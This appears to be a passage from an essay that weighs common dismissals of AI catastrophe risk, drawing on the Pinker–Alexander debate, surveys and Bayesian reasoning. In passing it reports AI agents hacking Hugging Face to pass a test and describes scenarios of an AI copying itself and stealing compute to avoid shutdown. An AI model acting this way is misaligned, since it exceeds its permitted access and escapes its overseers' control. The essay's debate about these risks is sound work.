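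Finally, research could frighten people about something that never happens. Hoes and Gilardi measured modest increases, but they asked about beliefs, not distress. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who study how to engage the public on AI, argue that messages about extinction haven't produced lasting public action, partly because people avoid thinking about death. Concern rises more when people hear about nearer harms, such as lost jobs, damaged relationships and poor mental health. If that is right, campaigners who dwell on extinction may cause dread without getting the support they want.

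Researchers can avoid causing much needless fear by reporting what they found, for example that a safeguard failed in 12 out of 100 tests, without adding a forecast of extinction. If the findings show a grave danger, the fear is warranted, and hiding the findings would take away people's chance to do something about the danger.

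## Common dismissals and what each one shows

Critics who object that research on catastrophe takes money from people being harmed now can still believe that the danger is real. Others dismiss the danger itself by attacking a particular scenario, the evidence, the track record of past warnings, or the people who give the warnings. Even if everything a critic says is true, the target of the criticism limits how much it can lower the estimated probability of catastrophe.

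Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the probability of doom at 99.9%, groups objections differently. His paper *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021) uses six categories: priorities, technical, AI safety, ethical, biased and miscellaneous. The table shows where some familiar dismissals fall.

| Target | Example | Yampolskiy's category |
|---|---|---|
| The scenario | We can always turn the AI off | Technical |
| The evidence | Nothing leads from current AI to human-level AI | Priorities |
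| The track record | AI has existed for 65 years without destroying humanity | Miscellaneous |
| The speakers | Safety researchers don't write code | Biased |

Yampolskiy's list is useful for looking up a reply, but its "biased" category mixes objections about safety researchers with objections that supposedly come from the critics' own bias. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023), in a longer survey also called *AI Risk Skepticism*, sort objections by "the type of mistaken thinking involved", which assumes that every objection is mistaken. They helpfully distinguish denialists, who think the danger doesn't exist, from sceptics, who accept some risk but doubt its extent. These sceptics want more research, so they already agree with a call for study.

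### Absurd scenarios

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, co-written by Scott Alexander. In one ending, a superintelligent AI cures most diseases and ends poverty, then releases biological weapons in major cities and sends drones after the survivors. Many people find such stories ridiculous. In *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, Wennerberg (2026) describes asking the technology critic Paris Marx why people who fear extinction have so little to do with people who protest against data centres. The audience laughed at the question. Marx has called apocalypse scenarios a "science fictional storyline".

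Wennerberg partly blames how people deliver the warnings. Evan Hubinger gave a more than 10% chance of extinction in the tone of a "fun little factoid". The safety researcher Buck Shlegeris gave perhaps a 20% chance that AI would leave people dead, enslaved or otherwise unable to live normally within a year, but added many dry qualifications. Listeners reasonably expect someone who believes such a thing to sound alarmed, but tone is poor evidence of whether the estimate is right.

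Completely refuting the ending of *AI 2027* would hardly change the probability of catastrophe, because such a detailed story was always very unlikely to come true exactly. Suppose someone gives catastrophe a 10% chance, and this story accounts for a thousandth of that. If the story is impossible, the estimate falls to 9.99%. The same applies to the paperclip maximiser, an imagined AI that turns human bodies into paperclips because someone told it to make as many as possible. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), Steven Pinker names it as the first of many "preposterous" scenarios. People can also make the opposite mistake and think catastrophe more likely because vivid stories make it easy to picture.

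A critic can lower the probability much further by attacking a step that many scenarios share. Besides the claim about distraction, Swoboda and colleagues examine two arguments of this kind. One is that humanity would pass several checkpoints before a superintelligence could kill everyone, and could stop at any of them. People would have to build it, let it control the resources it runs on, automate the economy, give it access to terrible weapons and fail to switch it off. Pinker's advice about a malevolent, all-powerful computer was "don't build one". In 2016 Eric Schmidt, then chairman of Google's parent company, asked whether people wouldn't notice and turn the computers off. By 2023 Schmidt himself was describing AI as an existential risk, though mainly because of misuse.

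Swoboda and colleagues reply that a superintelligence could make money on financial markets, hack weapons systems and copy itself to other computers, so the later checkpoints would fail. They think the first checkpoint is more promising, but only if developers can recognise a dangerous system before they finish it and agree to stop. No leading company joined the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute proposed in 2023.

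Part of this reply is true by definition. Swoboda and colleagues define superintelligence as something far better than people at nearly everything, including planning and persuasion, so it would win. A system that was superhuman at hacking but mediocre at managing people might still lose. OpenAI was able to pause some of its work after its agents broke into Hugging Face. Checkpoints should therefore lower the probability somewhat, and by more if people would recognise them in time. Finding out whether they would takes research, so anyone who relies on checkpoints has a good reason to support it.

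The other argument is that AI becomes dangerous only through human failings such as recklessness and poor foresight, so we can prevent a catastrophe by correcting them, without studying AI takeover. But telling an engineer to be more careful doesn't help much if they don't know whether the danger lies in the training method or in the agent's internet access.

### Pinker and Alexander on intelligence

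On 20 September 2026, Alexander, annoyed by some of Pinker's social media posts, challenged him to a public debate about AI. Pinker declined six days later in his open letter, which set out his arguments. Alexander published a reply on 6 October, and Pinker answered at much greater length on 23 November.

In his argument about intelligence, Pinker disputes a step that most takeover scenarios need. He objects to treating intelligence as a quantity of power that one can extrapolate from animals to dull people, clever people, AI and finally an omniscient superintelligence. He thinks any intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and is limited by what it can learn about the world through observation and experiment.

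Alexander answers that he needs to claim only that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, and that later models will be more intelligent still. Progress will eventually slow, but nobody has a convincing reason to think it will stop just short of human ability.

Alexander also points to Pinker's record. In 2022 both took part in a debate about some of Gary Marcus's examples of AI failures. GPT-2 and GPT-3 couldn't say how many trophies were on a table after someone put down two and then added another. Alexander predicted that larger models would overcome such failures, and by his account Pinker guessed that they wouldn't. GPT-4 could answer the trophy question. In 2023 Pinker noted that AI systems couldn't infer that someone alive in the morning and the evening was also alive in the afternoon, and he doubted that AI would improve exponentially.

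As evidence that "intelligence" names one thing, Alexander cites the finding that people who are good at one mental task tend to be good at others. Researchers have found similar patterns in rats and primates. AI models that translate better also tend to write better sonnets and make better political forecasts. The AI pattern is weaker evidence than it looks, because companies usually give a new model more data and computing power and train it on many skills at once. Its abilities could then improve together without a common cause.

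Alexander has the stronger argument about what AI can do. Pinker would struggle to name a level of ability at which his objection predicted that progress would stop, and models have since solved problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. But Pinker's point about experiments still holds. Even a brilliant drug designer has to wait for clinical trials, and an AI trying to invent a weapon or run an economy would face similar delays. These delays make a sudden takeover less likely, but they do much less to rule out misuse or a gradual loss of control.

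A very capable system could also be harmless. Pinker has mocked the idea that an intelligent tool would develop "an alpha-male lust for domination". In *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker Debate AI Scaling*, a discussion of the 2022 exchange, a commenter replies that Pinker overlooks instrumental convergence, the tendency of agents with very different goals to seek the same means, such as more resources or staying switched on. For example, an AI told to fetch coffee couldn't fetch it if someone switched it off.

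Yann LeCun thinks this example requires engineers brilliant enough to build such a robot and careless enough to leave out obvious safeguards. The break-in at Hugging Face partly supports the commenter, because OpenAI's agents attacked another company just to pass a test. However, the engineers had deliberately relaxed the models' safety restrictions for that test, so LeCun could also cite the break-in.

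### Whether warnings backfire, and how the two men behaved

According to the subtitle of Pinker's open letter, the dangers of AI are real but "doomerism may be counterproductive". One reason, which Pinker gave in his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, is that people who think the world is ending may see no point in trying to save it. He cited a 2013 survey in four English-speaking countries, which asked about the future in general. Most respondents who thought our way of life would probably end within a century agreed that the future looked grim, "so we have to focus on looking after ourselves and those we love".

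That survey is weak evidence that warnings make people give up. It didn't test what caused anyone's pessimism, and someone can look after their family and still vote for a safety law. One critic of Steven Pinker's book, who examined one section in detail, replies that at least some writers on technological risk have thought about these effects. That critic, for example, has endorsed "conditional optimism", the economist Paul Romer's term for hope that depends on what people do. A call for study reflects the same kind of hope, since there would be little point in studying a danger that nobody could reduce.

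Even if Pinker is right about the effect of warnings, that shouldn't lower anyone's estimate of the danger, because a warning can do harm whether or not the danger is real.

Each man also complained about the other's behaviour. Alexander accused Pinker of saying, or promoting others who said, that people fear AI only because they are male, that their "unconventional lifestyles" make them untrustworthy, and that they should be laughed out of the room. He called Pinker's public writing on the subject "dishonorable". Pinker apologised for any offence, praised Alexander's integrity and said he had never publicly criticised Alexander, who he thought was taking criticism of ideas personally. Pinker also objected to Alexander's challenge to a contest with an audience vote, which he thought would reward clever insults over truth. Alexander agreed that such debates are bad for finding the truth, but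 said that wasn't why he had proposed one.

Pinker is right that attacking an idea differs from attacking a person, but he hasn't always kept to that distinction. In remarks quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), he wrote that the people who discuss existential threats from AI share "a bad epistemic habit" of piling one dubious assumption on another. This criticizes how a group of people think, though much more mildly than the insults Alexander lists, and how politely either man argues is not evidence about AI.

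By the end of their exchange, Pinker and Alexander disagreed less than its tone suggests. Pinker's *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026) criticizes Alexander's estimates of the chance that AI wipes out humanity, which have ranged from one in five to one in three. Robbins's satirical *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (2026) quotes Pinker's description of such figures as "moods with decimal points". Robbins also notes that both men think AI is dangerous and should be regulated but not banned. Pinker is therefore mainly arguing against a prediction. Someone could accept his whole argument, lower their estimate from 25% to 1%, and still have good reason to fund research on the risk.

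### Unfalsifiable stories

The best version of the complaint about evidence comes from *Unfalsifiable Stories of Doom* (2025) by Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, three founders of Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work. They wanted to answer critics who say their work will destroy the world, but found no standard argument to respond to, so they chose Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* as the closest thing to one. Given its title, they expected a book full of evidence, but found "vague theoretical arguments" illustrated with long parables and analogies. The founders have an obvious interest in the matter, but readers can check their complaint against the book.

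Critics sometimes dismiss the claim that advanced AI will be catastrophically dangerous as unfalsifiable, meaning that no observation could count against it. Bayes' theorem shows how an observation could. Suppose someone thinks the claim has a 10% chance of being true. They think there is a 60% chance of seeing today's models evade their controls if it is true, and a 30% chance if it is false. If they see an evasion, their credence in the claim should rise to about 18%. If they look properly and don't see one, it should fall to about 6%.

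If bad behaviour by a model would raise an advocate's estimate of the danger, good behaviour must lower it. An advocate who treats bad behaviour as proof of danger, and good behaviour as proof that the model is clever enough to hide the danger, is counting every possible result as support. Advocates can be tempted to do this. A review of the first Mythos model argued that such a capable system was bound to look well behaved. If so, good behaviour is weak evidence of safety, but it is evidence of danger only if a dangerous model is more likely than a safe one to behave well.

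Critics sometimes also make the mistake of treating an unfalsifiable claim as a false one. If a theory fits every result equally well, the results don't change its probability, so they can't be used to support it. This is a serious problem for Yudkowsky and Soares, because near-certainty of extinction needs a great deal of support. It is a much smaller problem for someone who puts the probability at 1%, which an incomplete argument might justify.

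Unfalsifiable predictions can also undermine a call for study. If no finding could reassure the people asking for research, their own views give them no reason to want it. They can answer this objection by saying in advance which results would lower their estimate of the risk, and by how much. *Against Doom and Pause AI*, a guide to critics' writings that includes an essay on "undefeatable" arguments for doom, complains that this kind of campaigning gets in the way of more useful work. Its examples are safety tests, criteria for releasing models, and interpretability research, which examines what happens inside models. So people who find the predictions untestable may still want much of the research.

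The simpler objection is that there is no evidence yet. It was stronger before AI agents began breaking into other companies' computers. Even then, the lack of evidence counted against the risk only to the extent that people had looked where evidence would appear if the risk were real.

### Past doomsdays

People have often predicted the end of the world, and they have always been wrong. How much this should lower the probability of an AI catastrophe depends on how closely the grounds for those predictions resemble the grounds for warnings about AI. Suppose 100 earlier warnings of extinction rested on much the same grounds, and all of them failed. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate the chance of something that has never happened, adds one correct warning and one failed warning to the record, which gives the next warning a 1 in 102 chance of being right, or about 1%.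 That would be a large reduction for anyone who started at 10%, but a 1% risk is still worth investigating by Richard Chappell's test.

Most failed doomsday predictions were very different from current warnings about advanced AI. A preacher's failed prediction from scripture is poor evidence about a warning from engineers who describe what they are building. The record is also one-sided, because nobody would be alive to count a prediction of extinction that came true. *Why Can't Steven Pinker and AI Safety Altruists Get Along?* (2018) argues, in reply to Pinker, that past mistakes can't justify dismissing every such worry. It adds that someone who knew the case for AI safety could think the risk small and still want to spend at least a modest amount on it.

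The 65 harmless years of AI that Yampolskiy mentions are even weaker evidence. For nearly all of that time, AI systems lacked the ability to destroy humanity, so the absence of a catastrophe doesn't show that they were safe.

### Who gains from the warnings

After Jacob Coxon's resignation, many people attributed the warnings to corporate self-interest. Ball's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* treats extinction as a story the AI industry has imposed on everyone else. The computer scientist Andrew Ng had already made more specific accusations in *The Psychology of AI Doom* (2025). He wrote that companies training large models had pushed governments to burden their competitors, including those that release models openly, and that a few entrepreneurs had used the supposed dangers to attract investors.

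Alexander answers that people with nothing to sell are just as worried. He points to the high estimates in AI Impacts' 2024 survey, where most respondents were academics with no company affiliation. Some people have also spoken out at financial risk to themselves. Daniel Kokotajlo, who puts the chance that AI kills everyone at about 80%, could have lost $2 million in shares when he left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. A financial interest can also give someone a reason to dismiss the risk. LeCun, who isn't worried, runs an AI company worth $3 billion.

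Several company leaders also had these fears before they ran AI companies. Dario Amodei, who now heads Anthropic, was discussing the danger of superintelligence in 2013, when neither Anthropic nor OpenAI existed and he didn't work in technology. In 2017, while working at OpenAI, Amodei hired an adviser, Page Hedley, who suggested a coalition of AI companies to avoid a "catastrophic" arms race. Hedley recalled a meeting in which OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept asking how the company could raise more money and win. Concern about safety seems to have hindered fundraising, at least in that meeting.

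This is strong evidence that the leaders didn't invent the fear to sell products, but weaker evidence that companies don't take advantage of it, because someone can sincerely fear extinction and also lobby for rules that happen to hurt a rival. Alexander's claim that outsiders are "just as concerned" as insiders needs a direct comparison, and the survey figures he quotes don't separate the two groups. He goes too far when he calls every story about corporate motives "clearly false".

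Suppose, though, that the charge were entirely true. Someone starts with a 1% credence in an AI catastrophe, then hears a warning that they think is ten times as likely if the danger is real as if it isn't. Their credence rises to about 9%. If they later learn that the speaker would have given the warning in any case, their credence should return to 1%. It shouldn't fall lower, because a warning that would have been given either way isn't evidence against the danger. If other people independently gave the same warning, their credence should stay above 1%.

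Self-interested warnings are also a poor reason to refuse a study. If companies exaggerate or understate the danger of their products, the public needs someone else to measure it.

Critics of the warnings have interests too. *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) describes social media accounts that accused people who warn about AI of running a paid campaign to advance left-wing causes or entrench OpenAI and Anthropic. Johnston argues that industry insiders and political groups who want AI left unregulated were promoting these accusations, but grants that many of the groups warning about AI are well funded. If funding discredited an argument, it would discredit the arguments of both sides. Marcus shows how to reject a claim without discrediting the person who made it. He considers Coxon's scenario absurd, but he begins by correcting false claims about Coxon, including that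 Coxon had been an entry-level employee.

### Whether sceptics have read enough

Advocates also dismiss critics, by saying that the critics don't know the subject. Yampolskiy writes that it is difficult for "a sharp mind" to study the best literature on AI risk and remain unconvinced. Some survey evidence supports a weaker version of this claim. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked 111 people with experience in machine learning about nine statements and several technical terms. Two-thirds were academics, and about 9% worked on AI safety.

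Many respondents didn't know the basic vocabulary of AI safety. For example, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or had heard only the name, while 21% knew it well or fairly well. Those least familiar with such terms tended to be the least concerned. Another term was scalable oversight, which means methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Among respondents who knew it well or fairly well, 15% agreed that we can always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the others.

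Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research. But people who already worry about AI are more likely to read about it, which would also make scepticism more common among people unfamiliar with the research. This is a particular problem in the sample because most of its safety researchers came through the Cambridge fellowship that supported Field's own work. They knew the terms, were worried, and had chosen to work on AI safety.

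The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that people overstate catastrophic risks was weak (−0.23), so differences in one account for only about 5% of the variation in the other. About 10% of those invited took part, and people interested in safety may have been more willing to do so.

Field's experiment partly tests the two explanations. Participants each read one of four short passages, chosen at random. Three warned about advanced technology, and the fourth was a news article that didn't mention extinction. If ignorance were the main cause of scepticism, the warnings should have raised concern, but opinions hardly changed. This is only weak evidence against Field's explanation, because 87 people divided among four passages are too few to reveal a small effect, and people learn little from five minutes of reading. AI Impacts' 2023 survey is also evidence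 against it, since researchers who had thought little about smarter-than-human machines gave the same median estimate of the risk as everyone else.

In the survey, 43% of the experts agreed that catastrophic risks are generally overstated, but 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about them. These figures add up to 120%, so at least about a fifth of the experts must have agreed with both statements. Only 17% thought safety work often slows important progress and wastes time. Evidently, many of the experts who consider the risks overstated don't oppose studying them.

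### Stopping at the first layer

Timothy Gowers has noticed that people who object to worries about extinction often think of an objection, find it convincing, and don't check whether anyone has answered it. One example is the objection that we could simply switch a dangerous AI off. The usual answer is that a capable AI would foresee the attempt and copy itself elsewhere. A critic can reply that the largest models need thousands of specialised chips, so there are few places for a copy to run. Someone worried about AI can answer that a system able to hack could steal computing time, as criminals already do. The critic might then ask how long it could do so before anybody noticed, which is something researchers can measure.

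Advocates of studying these risks also end their arguments too early. When people say we could just switch a dangerous AI off, Yampolskiy answers that computer viruses are a simple kind of malevolent AI and nobody can just turn those off. But a virus is a tiny program that runs on almost any computer, and today's largest models are too big to do that. Michael Shermer, the founder of *Skeptic* magazine, has objected that doomsday scenarios need a long chain of events and that breaking any link would prevent the disaster. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy call this incorrect because AI is already harmful. AI may already be harmful, but that doesn't make every event in a long chain any more likely to happen.

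Yampolskiy uses expert opinion inconsistently. He defines denial of AI risk as doubt that contradicts "the scientific consensus", but when critics claim that most AI researchers aren't worried, he replies that "you don't get to vote on reality or truth". A majority of experts should count as evidence in both cases or in neither. Critics who trust experts only when those experts aren't worried make the same mistake.
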